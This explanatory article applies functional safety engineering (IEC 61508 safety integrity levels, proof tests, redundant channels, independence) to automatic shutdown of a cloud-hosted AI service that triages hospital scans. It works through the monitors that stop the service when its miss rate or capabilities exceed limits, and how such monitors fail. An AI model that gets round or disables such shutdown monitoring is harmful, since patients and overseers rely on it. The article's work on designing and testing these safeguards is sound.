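# Automatic shutdown of AI services on infrastructure the developer does not control

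## What an automatic shutdown of a hosted AI service involves

An automatic shutdown function stops a system when a measured quantity crosses a set limit, without waiting for a person to decide. Chemical plants have long used such functions. An instrument reads the pressure in a vessel, a controller compares the reading with a limit, and a valve closes if the pressure is too high. The same kind of function can stop an AI service, meaning a trained model that customers reach over a network. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with these functions, and its main standards come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft revision of the field's basic standard, adds definitions for artificial intelligence to those of the 2010 edition.

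A plant operator owns the vessel, the controller and the valve, but many AI services run on computers owned by neither the company that built the model nor the customer who relies on it. This complicates shutdown because the people who want to stop the service may work for a different firm from those who can.

### A triage service for hospital scans

Suppose a hospital network produces more scans than its radiologists can read at once, so it uses an AI service to put urgent scans first in the queue. One company built the model, which runs in another company's cloud (computers that the second company rents out from its data centres). The hospital sends each scan to the cloud and receives an urgency score, which its worklist software uses to sort the queue. Radiologists still read every scan. The service normally misses 1% of critical scans by scoring them as not urgent. If the rate reaches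 3%, the service must stop, and the radiologists go back to reading scans in order of arrival. In a month with 1,000 critical scans, a 3% rate would mean 30 misses instead of the usual 10.

The network is invented, but its arrangement is ordinary. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) examines a hospital in Singapore where one firm supplied the model, a second supplied the platform that connected it to the hospital, and scans were routinely read in order of arrival before AI was introduced. The 1% figure is generous, since the triage system in Singapore recognised between 82% and 93% of the scans at a given urgency level. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites pooled sensitivities above 80% for triage tools, so these tools could miss nearly one case in five. The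 example uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

When the AI misses a finding, the patient loses the benefit of the AI and also drops behind everyone whose scan received a higher score. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated about a million chest X-rays passing through a Hamburg university hospital, once in order of arrival and once in an order set by an AI classifier. The most urgent finding on their list was pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. With the classifier, the average wait for a report on a pneumothorax fell from 80.1 minutes to 35.6, but the longest wait rose from 890 minutes to 1,178 because the classifier overlooked some cases and put them at the end of the queue.

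The company that built the model is the *developer*. The hospital network, which uses the model in its own work, is the *deployer*. The company that owns and operates the machines is the *host*. One firm can fill two of these roles, and in practice there are often others, like the platform supplier in Singapore. The host can interrupt the service unintentionally. For example, Sridharan and colleagues had to exclude some readings because a cloud server problem had taken the system down.

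### Measurement, decision and shutdown action

A shutdown function has three parts. IEC (2003), in its standard for process plants, calls them the sensor, the logic solver and the final element. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, illustrate them with a pressure gauge, a programmable safety controller and a shutdown valve. For the triage service they look like this:

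- Measurement: the hospital compares each radiologist's final report with the score that the model gave, and counts the critical scans that scored low.
- Decision: a program works out the miss rate from those counts and compares it with 3%.
- Shutdown action: the scores stop reaching the worklist, and the queue returns to order of arrival.

All three have to work. Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* that in a design with a single chain, a dangerous fault in one part can make the whole system dangerous. Suppose a software change at the hospital stops the final reports from reaching the monitor. No new misses enter the count, so the displayed rate stays at 1% and every screen looks normal, but the shutdown function no longer works.

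The parts can also have different owners. The hospital owns the reports, the developer may own the program that computes the rate, and the model runs on the host's machines. The last step can happen in either of two places. The hospital can make its own worklist ignore the scores, which protects only its own patients. Or someone can stop the model in the cloud, which may cut off every hospital that shares it. Who can do that depends on the hosting arrangement.

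Measurement is probably the hardest part to automate, because checking the AI's result requires a radiologist's reading, which comes late. The triage service eventually gets this check for every scan, because a radiologist reads them all. When AI reports scans without a radiologist, there is no such check, and *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the scans the AI called normal.

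Engineers call this kind of function a *safety function*, an action that brings a system to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specified hazard arises. In the example, the hazard is that critical scans wait at the back of the queue. A *demand* is an occasion when the safety function is needed, so one arises when the true miss rate reaches 3%. Between demands, while the model still misses only 1%, a broken shutdown function harms nobody, so the fault can stay hidden for a long time.

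The function can fail in two ways. In a *missed trip*, the true rate has passed 3% and the service keeps running. In a *false trip*, the service stops although its true rate is still 1%, perhaps because a run of difficult cases raised the count for a week.

### Where stopping is safe and where it does harm

The IEC lists "false trip" as another name for a "safe failure". Calling this failure safe makes sense for a machine that is harmless when stopped. If a press stops for no reason, its owner loses some production, but nobody is hurt.

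Other systems have no such resting position. Klüver and colleagues contrast industrial machinery, where halting all movement usually counts as safe, with aircraft in flight, moving cars and heart pacemakers. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison between two machines that use AI to recognise their surroundings. A robot vacuum cleaner is safe once it is off, but a driverless vehicle may have to slow down gradually and send warning signals, because cutting its vision at speed would cause the accident the shutdown was supposed to prevent.

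A *safe state* is therefore the condition that the safety function puts the system into. IEC notes that some safe states exist only while someone or something keeps controlling the process, and that a system may pass through several intermediate states on the way. Both points apply to the hospital, where the safe state is a queue in order of arrival with radiologists working through it. Stopping the server is only a step towards that state. The software must also re-sort the scans already waiting by arrival time. Otherwise the critical scans that the model scored low, which prompted the shutdown, stay at the bottom of the queue.

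The hospital also needs a fallback that works once the service has shut down. The US rule on triage software, as the legal publisher FindLaw reproduces it, describes a device that runs in parallel with the standard of care, "which remains the default option for all cases". Whether a hospital can still deliver that standard at full volume depends on staffing. In Singapore, the median time to write a report fell from two minutes to about half a minute when radiologists had both the sorted list and an AI tool that drafted reports. A department that cut its reading hours to match, and then lost both tools overnight, would not have enough staff hours to handle its full volume.

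Even with a well-staffed fallback, a patient with a pneumothorax waits about 45 minutes longer on average while the AI is off, by the Hamburg figures. At the setting that produced the 35.6-minute average, the classifier missed 18% of pneumothorax cases, six times the example's 3% limit. The average wait was still less than half the average when cases were handled in order of arrival. Judged by average waiting time alone, the hospital would have no reason to shut the AI off at a 3% miss rate.

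The case for the limit therefore has to rest on other arguments. One is that the longest waits fall on the few patients whose scans drop down the queue, and who would have done better with no AI at all. Another is that a tripled miss rate has a cause, and the rate may keep rising until someone finds it. Both are good arguments, but neither shows where to set the limit, and false trips still have a downside. Baltruschat and colleagues also tested a milder remedy for the long waits, which moved any X-ray that had waited past a fixed time to the front. The longest pneumothorax wait fell from 1,178 minutes to 979, and the average rose by only about three minutes. A hospital with such a rule could accept a higher shutdown limit.

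### Four interventions that resemble an automatic shutdown

With a manual stop button, a person has to check the miss rate, believe it and decide to act, including at night and on holidays. Engineers disagree about whether an alarm that prompts an operator to press a button is a safety function. The IEC lets a human action form part of a safety system if the reliability calculation includes the operator. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis, takes a stricter view in Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, saying that there is no safety function without an automatic loop.

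In medicine, practice has roughly reached manual shutdown, and often not even that. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, hospitals frequently monitor radiology AI through informal feedback, retrospective audits and reports of adverse events. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* warns that models may stay in use while their performance degrades unnoticed, and calls for monitoring with a named owner and "stop rules". Poretschkin and colleagues require a process to update the application or, where necessary, shut it down in a controlled manner once it no longer meets its reliability targets, but neither this process nor the measures above amount to an automatic shutdown function.

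A government shutdown order comes from outside the service. An authority directs a company to stop the service, possibly for reasons that performance statistics don't measure, and the order works only if the company complies or someone enforces it.

A rollback replaces the current version of the model with an earlier one, and the service continues. This helps if an update caused the extra misses, but not if the hospital bought new scanners whose images suit neither version. *High Time for Pathology AI*, on AI that examines tissue samples, treats rollback and suspension as separate tools. It recommends a rollback plan for each update, and stop thresholds that lead to temporary suspension when safety is at risk.

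A throttle limits what the service does without ending it. The hospital might keep using the AI to rank chest X-rays but stop using it for head scans, or the host might cap the number of requests. Myklebust and colleagues show a design, adapted from an international technical report on AI and functional safety, in which a supervising component compares the AI's outputs with a safe range. The component can restrict those outputs, which is a throttle, or switch to a backup such as a human or a simpler program, which is a shutdown with a fallback.

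### Performance limits and capability limits

The 3% rule is a performance limit that requires the service to stop when it gets worse at its job. Models degrade when scanners, imaging protocols or patient populations change, even if nobody modifies the model. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, which found degradation over time in 91% of them. This suggests that degradation is a common hazard, though the figure is not an estimate of how likely a particular hospital's tool is to degrade.

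A capability limit requires the service to stop if it can do, or has started to do, more than anyone approved. Suppose an update to the triage model makes it circle suspected bleeds on the images and remove normal-looking scans from the queue. Even if its miss rate improved to 0.5%, the service would no longer belong to its original device class, because the US rule describes triage software as a device that does not mark locations in the image or remove cases from the reading queue. The US medical device regulator, the FDA, also describes the category as giving no information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification.

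The two limits call for different measurements. Estimating the miss rate takes many scans, while a single circled image is enough to show that the service has exceeded the other limit. A model can also have an ability that no one has used yet, and finding it requires testing because counting events will not reveal it. Complaints are also a weaker safeguard for this second limit, because users have much less reason to report a triage service that helpfully points out bleeds than one that misses them.

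### Reliability, protection and obligation

A shutdown function of this kind needs a reliability target, which sets how often it may fail to act when the miss rate reaches 3%. There also has to be a way to check beforehand that the function meets the target. Functional safety engineers grade reliability in four bands called safety integrity levels.

How well the shutdown function is protected also matters. When the service stops, the developer may lose revenue and reputation, the host may lose a paying workload, and the hospital loses time. Any of them might be tempted to raise the limit from 3% to 5%, leave awkward cases out of the count, or disconnect the shutdown action during a busy week, and might then forget to restore it.

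It is also unclear who must meet the requirement. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the later edition of the process-plant standard, sets out what a safety system must achieve but expressly does not specify who must achieve it. Planning, project management and national regulation determine who is responsible. The owner is the obvious candidate in a plant, but the triage service has a developer, a deployer and a host, possibly in three countries. Contracts, existing law and the shutdown bills of 2026 may each apply to a different one.

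## How functional safety standards set a reliability target

IEC 61508 is the IEC's basic functional safety standard, and IEC 61511 is its offshoot for process plants. Manufacturers mostly use IEC 61508, to develop and certify equipment for several industries. Plant owners use IEC 61511, to build safety functions from equipment that is usually already certified. IEC 61508 leaves people who know the hazard to decide how reliable a particular shutdown, such as a hospital's, must be, and gives them a method for deciding.

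### From a hazard to a target

Analysts first estimate the risk the system would pose without a safety function, by listing what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how much harm it would cause. They then set a *tolerable risk*, which IEC 61508 defines as the risk that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". The safety function and any other protective measures must together reduce the estimated risk to the tolerable level.

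The lecture text *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the example of a tank whose pressure would exceed its design limit once every five years. The owner accepts this once in 10,000 years, so the frequency must fall by a factor of 2,000. A single safety function could achieve this if it failed on no more than one demand in 2,000. The owner could also combine a function that fails once in 100 demands with a second measure that fails once in 20.

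The figures for the triage service have to be invented. Suppose the model's miss rate climbs to 3% once every two years. If nothing stops the service, about 20 extra critical scans a month go to the back of the queue. The hospital decides it can accept a 1 in 400 chance of such delays in any year. The risk then has to fall by a factor of 200, so the shutdown function may fail on at most one demand in 200, a probability of 0.005.

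The reliability target can be lower if another measure also catches the problem. Suppose a monthly audit would catch nine in ten of these episodes early enough. The shutdown function then needs to reduce the risk only by a factor of 20, so it may fail on one demand in 20. This calculation assumes that no single event disables both the audit and the shutdown. Engineers also limit how much credit they give such measures. Lundteigen allows a plant's ordinary control system a factor of ten at most, because a larger claim would treat it as a designed safety function, and there is little reason to allow an informal audit more.

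The tolerable figure is the least technical part of this calculation and the hardest to defend. Lundteigen points out that anyone who sets one indirectly accepts that some people will be harmed. Offshore oil companies often start from an industry criterion, which allows the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, once in 10,000 years. A hospital would probably have to choose its own figure for delayed scans and persuade its clinicians that it is reasonable.

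A low failure probability also doesn't guarantee that the function reduces risk by much. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, argues that engineers in rail and air traffic management have concentrated on how often safety systems fail and neglected how much good they do when they work. He expresses the actual risk reduction as a subtraction:

actual reduction = maximum reduction − risk from failing to act − risk from acting wrongly

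The maximum is the risk reduction that a function that never failed would achieve. In the hospital example, this is less than the whole risk, because some patients have already waited too long by the time the count reaches 3%. The last term covers false trips, which Fowler treats as a new source of risk. A SIL limits only dangerous failures, so a shutdown function that stopped the triage service every week for no reason could still meet its SIL. IEC 61511 separately requires the specification to include a maximum rate of false trips.

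### The two SIL tables

IEC 61508 gives the limits of the four safety integrity levels in two tables, one for safety functions that rarely have to act and one for those that have to act often or continuously. The risk reduction column below is the inverse of PFDavg, the average probability that a safety function fails on demand.

| SIL | Low demand: PFDavg | Risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: PFH (dangerous failures per hour) |
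|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The hospital's target of 0.005 falls in the SIL 2 band. With the audit, the target is 0.05, which falls in SIL 1. The table stops at 10⁻⁵ because IEC considers this the best that a single, relatively complex system can achieve at present. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

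Functional safety standards measure the reliability of a safety function in one of two ways, depending on how often it is needed. If it is needed less than about once a year, the measure is the probability that it fails when needed. If it is needed more often, the measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour, because a demand is likely to arrive soon after the function breaks. Brakes on a machine that stops every few minutes are measured this second way.

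Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, a paper on protecting particle accelerators, calls the hourly targets 10,000 times more demanding. Most of that difference comes from the units, since a year has 8,760 hours. With one demand a year, a SIL 2 function at the least reliable end of its band fails on one demand in 100, which means an average of one accident in 100 years. That rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, close to the least reliable end of SIL 2 in the hourly column, so the two measures roughly agree at one demand a year, where they meet.

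### The calculation for a single chain

Take a shutdown function with one measurement, one decision program and one shutdown action, and no spare for any of them. Let λ be the rate at which it develops dangerous faults that nobody notices. Let T be the time between *proof tests*, the periodic tests that reveal such faults. The chance that the function has already failed is close to zero just after a test and rises to about λT just before the next one. Its average over the interval is half of that:

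PFDavg ≈ λT/2

With one undetected dangerous fault per million hours and a test every year, the approximation gives a probability of failure on demand of 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044, which is roughly one failure in 230 demands. This is within the SIL 2 band and just below the hospital's target of 0.005. The approximation holds as long as λT is far below 1.

The failure rate has to cover the whole chain, because the service keeps running if any of the three parts fails. Their failure probabilities therefore add. If each part had a rate of one failure per million hours, the combined failure probability would be about 0.013 and the function would drop to SIL 1, even though each part alone looked good enough for SIL 2. On a hosted service, these parts may belong to different companies, and each could truthfully report a satisfactory figure for its own part while the chain missed the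 target.

The test interval, T, is the easiest number to change. If the hospital tests the complete chain every month instead of every year, PFDavg falls from 0.013 to about 0.0011. If it tests every three years, PFDavg for even the better chain rises from 0.0044 to 0.013. Lundteigen describes how plant engineers recalculate PFDavg from the faults they find and shorten the test interval if the result is too high. She adds that frequent testing only compensates for unreliable equipment, and that owners should also consider replacing it.

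A proof test helps only with the faults it can find. Carrone's list of what to test in automatic protection systems includes every input device, the trip point, the response time, the manual stop and a check that the system works again afterwards. For the triage service, a tester would feed in cases with known misses and check that the count rises, that the program acts at 3% rather than 5%, that the scores stop and that the worklist re-sorts the waiting scans. Pressing a button and watching the server stop tests only the last step, so a fault in the measurement could still have gone unnoticed since the last complete test.

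The same equipment can reach a lower SIL if demands become more frequent. Suppose the developer updates the model every month, and one update in ten pushes the miss rate to 3%. That makes 1.2 demands a year, which moves the function to the high-demand column. The hospital's tolerable risk of 1 in 400 a year corresponds to about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which still requires SIL 2. But for a single chain, PFH is approximately λ, because the calculation doesn't count yearly tests when demands come more often than that. With λ at one failure per million hours, the chain that passed as SIL 2 now reaches only SIL 1.

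### Fault tolerance and systematic capability

A satisfactory PFDavg or PFH is one of three conditions for claiming a SIL. The second is a minimum *hardware fault tolerance*, the number of dangerous faults that a part of the chain can have and still work. A single sensor has a tolerance of zero, and two sensors, either of which can trigger the shutdown, have a tolerance of one. IEC requires this minimum because failure rates are easy to underestimate, which can give a weak design a satisfactory PFDavg or PFH.

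Equipment with a long and well-documented record needs no fault tolerance for SIL 1 or for SIL 2 at low demand. It needs a fault tolerance of one for SIL 2 at high demand and for SIL 3, and two for SIL 4. Without such a record, engineers classify the device as simple or complex and calculate its *safe failure fraction*, the share of its failures that either lead to the safe state or are detected in time for someone to act. Controllers that run software usually count as complex. A single complex device can support SIL 2 only if the fraction is at least 90%. Between 60% and 90% it can support SIL 1, and below 60% IEC doesn't allow it to be used alone.

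In the triage service, a broken connection between the hospital's reports and the monitor is a dangerous, hidden failure. The developer could write the program so that a day without reports also stops the scores. A broken connection would then lead to the safe state, which raises the safe failure fraction and lowers λ. But the hospital would get a false trip whenever the connection dropped for a day.

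The third condition, *systematic capability*, concerns faults that people build in. A valve can stick because it has corroded, but software doesn't wear out, so a calculation based on component wear can't predict its faults. According to Carrone, all software faults are systematic, because they come from a wrong specification, a design error or a careless change, and appear whenever the right circumstances arise. His example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software, which engineers had reused from the Ariane 4, tried to store a number too large for the space available. The backup guidance computer shut down, and the main one, which was running the same software, shut down a moment later. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds after the start of the flight sequence.

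IEC 61508 handles such faults by regulating how people develop the system. Systematic capability runs from SC 1 to SC 4, with more rigorous work required at higher levels. The standard lists techniques for each level and rates them as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended. For instance, developers should use a strongly typed programming language at every level, while automated checks for error-prone code become highly recommended only at SIL 3 and SIL 4. According to Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, more than 200 requirements contribute to 16 properties the finished software should have, including correctness, predictability and freedom from common-cause faults.

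How much this proves is debatable. IEC accepts that in general nobody can put a probability on systematic failures, but it lets a developer who has met all the requirements claim the target. Carrone writes that good development methods don't necessarily achieve the intended SIL, and that even when they do, nobody could prove it. A SIL 2 claim for a program therefore combines a calculation about the hardware with a judgement about how well the program was developed.

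For a hosted AI service, the judgement probably matters more than the calculation. A host can replace a failed machine within minutes, so the shutdown function is more likely to stop working because someone renamed a field in the radiology reports, let a password expire or changed a cloud permission. One hidden fault per million hours is one every 114 years, which is hard to believe for connections that three companies keep changing.

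IEC 61508 provides no rate for faults of this kind, but the earlier formula gives a rough estimate of their effect. Suppose a change silently breaks the shutdown once every five years. With yearly tests, the function would be broken about 10% of the time, too often even for SIL 1. With monthly tests the share falls to about 0.8%, and with daily tests to less than 0.03%. Running an automated test of a software chain is much easier than closing a valve in a running plant, so the hospital can test far more often than a plant owner. It must still ensure that each test restores the function properly, since Carrone warns that very frequent testing brings more human error.

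### What shutdown drills can prove

For modest targets, the hospital could skip the argument about workmanship and simply test the shutdown many times. If the function fails with probability p on each demand, the chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below a limit, the hospital needs a run of successes so long that a function with a failure probability equal to the limit would have only a 5% chance of producing it. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 with p set to the limit gives n of about 3/p.

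| Limit on failure probability | Band whose upper limit this is | Drills without a failure | At one drill a week | At one drill a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | about 300 | 6 years | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | SIL 3 | about 3,000 | 58 years | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 | about 30,000 | 577 years | 82 years |

These counts apply only if no drill fails. With one failure, the hospital would need about 475 drills instead of 300 to support a limit of 1 in 100. Its own target of 1 in 200 takes about 600 drills without a failure, or 20 months of daily drills.

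The drills also have to be independent and resemble real demands. If a tester feeds the same 100 scans into the same program 3,000 times, the program will do the same thing each time, and the hospital will learn little more than it did from the first run. A useful set of drills would vary the kind of scan, how fast the miss rate rises, the load on the system and the time of day. Running the drills on a copy of the service is quick and harms no patient, but it doesn't test the real worklist or cloud permissions, where many of the faults are likely to be.

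The evidence applies only to the software version that the hospital tested, because a new version may contain a new fault. At the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California, where Carrone worked, engineers treated every new download of safety software as a major modification and repeated the full acceptance test. If the shutdown program changes monthly, daily drills yield about 30 successes per version, which supports an upper limit of roughly 1 in 10 on the probability of failure, barely SIL 1. The developer can avoid this by keeping the shutdown program separate from the model and unchanged when the model is updated. Drill results can then accumulate over years of model updates, provided that the updates don't alter the data the shutdown depends on.

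The same calculation applies to records from ordinary use. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) puts the requirement for a SIL 4 claim at 300 million failure-free hours, about 34,000 years for one installation. Pooling records from many installations shortens the time needed. Lundteigen cites a suggestion from the certification company Exida of 30 million hours across at least ten applications, which 1,000 devices would accumulate in 3.4 years. She also notes that an upgrade can invalidate the earlier record. A widely used triage product might reach such totals, but only if the hospitals share their failure data and run the same version.

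A daily drill serves as a proof test. It shows that the chain works that day and limits how long a fault can stay hidden. The hospital gets this benefit from the first drill, but it needs hundreds of drills to support a claim about the failure rate.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The current edition dates from 2010. The IEC circulated a draft of the third edition in February 2025, and national committees had until 9 May 2025 to vote on it. Analog Devices expects publication in late 2026 or early 2027. A catalogue entry for the part that defines the standard's terms lists a publication date of 7 September 2026, but its status is still "Not Published". The draft's wording may change before publication.

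The draft keeps the SIL bands and their limits. Software developers will choose techniques according to systematic capability instead of SIL. This mostly corrects the terminology, because a program's development history was only one part of a SIL claim. The draft also sets minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess a safety function.

The draft sorts AI software into three technology classes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. Broadly, developers can build and review class I software with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified adequate methods for class III. IEC applies the draft directly to class I, and to class II together with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. IEC gives no such route for class III software, but says the SIL concept can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

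The draft also requires analysts to consider malicious and unauthorised actions when they assess hazards. It refers readers to separate security standards for how to prevent these actions. The failure probabilities in the SIL tables do not include the chance that someone disables the shutdown on purpose.

### Whether a SIL means anything for an AI service

Many engineers would object that a SIL makes no sense for AI software. Developers can check conventional software against its specification, but a trained model has no complete specification because its behaviour comes from data, and reviewers can't read its parameters the way they read a program. The 2010 edition marks AI for fault correction as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards, in an entry quoted by Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland. Lundteigen concludes that the edition does not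 permit AI, but the text is somewhat narrower. The entry concerns a control system that uses AI to repair or rearrange itself after a fault, and "not recommended" still allows a justified exception.

For the triage service, the objection concerns the model, but the SIL applies to the function that shuts it down. Fowler quotes a note in IEC 61508 that a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element, or component". It belongs to a safety function. In a chemical plant, the function that closes the valve has a SIL and the vessel does not, however poorly engineers understand the reaction inside it. The triage model corresponds to the vessel. The shutdown function counts misses, compares a rate with 3% and switches off the scores. A programmer can specify and check all of this without knowing how the model reads an X-ray.

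Under the same note, companies can call a controller "SIL 2" only in the sense that it could support a safety function up to SIL 2. IEC also rules out a final SIL for part of a safety function. A host could show that its stop command is reliable enough for a SIL 2 function, but it could not sell a SIL 2 shutdown by itself, because the safety function begins with a radiologist's report in the hospital.

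The reply no longer works if the shutdown function itself uses AI. Braband and Schäbe argue that an AI system which performs a safety task can need a SIL like any other control system, and that its statistical errors must then count toward the allowance for dangerous failures. Suppose the hospital used a second AI model, instead of the radiologists' reports, to find the missed scans faster. If that model failed to detect the rise in one episode out of 20, it would add 0.05 to the failure probability, ten times the hospital's entire allowance. Even without a second model, a statistical trigger can miss a real rise because of chance variation in the sample, and λT/2 does not include that error.

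Braband and Schäbe also suggest that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it. Triage doesn't meet that condition, even though a radiologist reads every scan. The hazard is delay, and the radiologist can't correct the position in the queue of a scan that nobody has opened yet.

The triage model also affects the target through the demand rate, where the sceptics have a better argument. Plant engineers can use decades of records to estimate how often a control valve sticks. The hospital has perhaps a year or two of records for a model that the developer keeps changing, so its estimate of one demand every two years could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true rate were five demands a year, a shutdown function that passed at SIL 2 would be inadequate even if it worked exactly as designed. The hospital should start with a pessimistic demand rate, record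 every time the miss rate reaches the limit, and recalculate the target whenever the developer changes how often it updates the model.

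## What makes a shutdown function independent

A shutdown function is of little use if the event that breaks the AI model breaks it too. Engineers therefore want it to be *independent*, meaning that no single failure can disable it, and no failure of the system it controls can either.

These two conditions require different designs. The hospital needs a second chain of measurement, decision and shutdown action if shutdown must still work after any single failure. One chain is enough if shutdown only has to work when the triage model fails, provided that everything the chain depends on is separate from the model. IEC accepts a single chain for SIL 1 and often for SIL 2.

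### Functional, physical and organisational independence

Functional independence means that the shutdown works without anything the controlled system produces. Suppose the monitor takes its list of scans from the triage model's log. If the model crashes on some scans and never logs them, the miss count leaves them out. The hospital should take the list from its image archive instead.

The radiologists' reports may also depend on the model, because a radiologist who sees a "not urgent" score before reading a scan may be more likely to overlook a finding the model missed. That miss would then never be counted. The hospital could hide the score until the radiologist signs the report, although the scan's position in the queue would still partly reveal it.

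Physical independence concerns equipment, power, networks and buildings. Two servers in one rack stop together if the rack loses power.

Organisational independence means the people who check the shutdown function did not design it and do not answer to those who did. IEC requires a functional safety assessment, an independent review of whether the work meets the standard. According to Lundteigen, an outside company often does this. Process plants must have an assessment before start-up and at intervals during operation, for example every five years. The assessors usually visit for a day or two and spot-check the main documents. In her sample checklist, they check whether the designers separated safety functions from other functions in both hardware and software, and whether channels that back each other up sit on separate circuit cards.

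Five years between assessments may suit a plant that rarely changes, but a triage model updated monthly would go through 60 versions in that time. The hospital should therefore also order an assessment whenever somebody changes the shutdown program or the data it uses.

### Two channels and the beta factor

Suppose the hospital adds a second complete chain, or *channel*, and either one can stop the scores. As in the earlier example, each channel develops one hidden dangerous fault per million hours, and the hospital tests both once a year. A single channel has a PFDavg of about 0.0044. At time t after a test, each channel has failed with a probability of about λt, so the probability that both have failed is about (λt)². The average over the test interval T is:

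PFDavg ≈ (λT)²/3

With λT at 0.00876, this gives about 0.000026, which is in the SIL 4 band. Squaring 0.0044 would give 0.000019, which is too low because the two channels' chances of being broken peak at the same time, just before the test.

The formula assumes that the channels never fail for the same reason. A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several supposedly separate parts at once. Engineers describe how common such events are with the *beta factor*, β, the share of a channel's dangerous failures that also disable the other channel. The formula then becomes:

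PFDavg ≈ [(1 − β)λT]²/3 + βλT/2

The last term is the single-channel formula with a failure rate of βλ, because two channels offer no more protection than one against a shared failure.

| β | From separate failures | From shared failures | PFDavg | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000026 | 0 | 0.000026 | SIL 4 |
| 1% | 0.000025 | 0.000044 | 0.000069 | SIL 4 |
| 10% | 0.000021 | 0.00044 | 0.00046 | SIL 3 |
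| 50% | 0.000006 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 | SIL 2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | SIL 2 |

If 10% of failures are shared, they account for about 95% of the probability that the shutdown fails. The second channel then makes the shutdown roughly ten times less likely to fail, and a third would add almost nothing. To do better, the hospital has to remove shared causes or find them sooner. It could test one channel in January and the other in July. If the tester checks the other channel whenever a test finds a fault, either test would reveal a shared fault, which would halve the contribution of shared failures.

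A second channel still helps a weak design. When each of the three parts in a chain fails once per million hours, the chain has a PFDavg of 0.013, above the hospital's target of 0.005. Two such chains with a β of 10% have a PFDavg of about 0.0015, which meets the target, but the pair misses it if β is above roughly 37%.

β is hard to estimate. IEC 61508 offers a scoring method that considers separation, diversity and similar measures, and for a pair of hardware channels it gives values of 10% or less. Two programs that run under the same cloud account could easily share more of their failures than that.

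The IEC's fault tolerance rule allows a considerably higher safety integrity level (SIL) to be claimed when channels are added. In an example by Lundteigen, three channels that each reach at most SIL 2 alone together reach SIL 4. The rule sets only the maximum claim, which can still be lowered by an average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) that includes failures shared between channels.

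Adding a second channel also causes more false trips, because either channel can stop the service by mistake. Many industrial plants use three channels and shut down when any two signal a trip. This arrangement still works if one channel breaks, and a single false alarm does not cause a shutdown, but it is just as vulnerable to failures that affect several channels at once.

### How process plants separate shutdown from control

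In a chemical plant, the control system keeps the pressure or level near its intended value, and the shutdown system acts when control fails. Under IEC 61511, the owner can either build the control system to the safety standard or keep it separate enough that it cannot compromise the shutdown system. If one controller does both jobs, any hardware or software that could interfere with the shutdown function has to meet that function's requirements.

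If a shutdown system shares a sensor with the control system, one fault can both create the need for a shutdown and prevent it. Suppose the level sensor in a tank sticks at half full. The control system keeps filling the tank, and the shutdown system, which reads the same sensor, does nothing. IEC 61511 does not allow this kind of sharing unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is still acceptable.

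The same thing could happen at the hospital if a software update changed how the archive labels images from a new scanner. The model would misread these images, and the monitor would leave them out of its count because it could no longer match them to their reports. The actual miss rate would then rise without a rise in the displayed rate. A β estimated from failures of the two shutdown channels would not cover this fault, because the fault also causes the demand for a shutdown. The hospital has to look for such faults separately.

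### An AI component under a simpler monitor

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that sorts AI software into three classes, also sorts it by how people use it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged. The usage levels are:

- Level A: the AI runs inside the safety-related system.
- Level B: engineers use the AI only to develop that system.
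- Level C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often demands arise.
- Level D: the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, "due to sufficient segregation and behaviour control".

The level matters most for class III software, which has no recognised route to approval at levels A to C. Deep learning models are likely to fall into class II or class III. At level D, the existing standards are enough for every class, even for a model that continues to learn while in use. A developer therefore has good reason to claim level D, using an argument like this:

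1. The hospital does not rely on the model to keep the risk tolerable.
2. The monitor detects every dangerous way in which the model can go wrong, and does so in time.
3. The shutdown leads to a state that really is safe.
4. No failure of the model, and no cause that it shares with the monitor, can disable the monitor.
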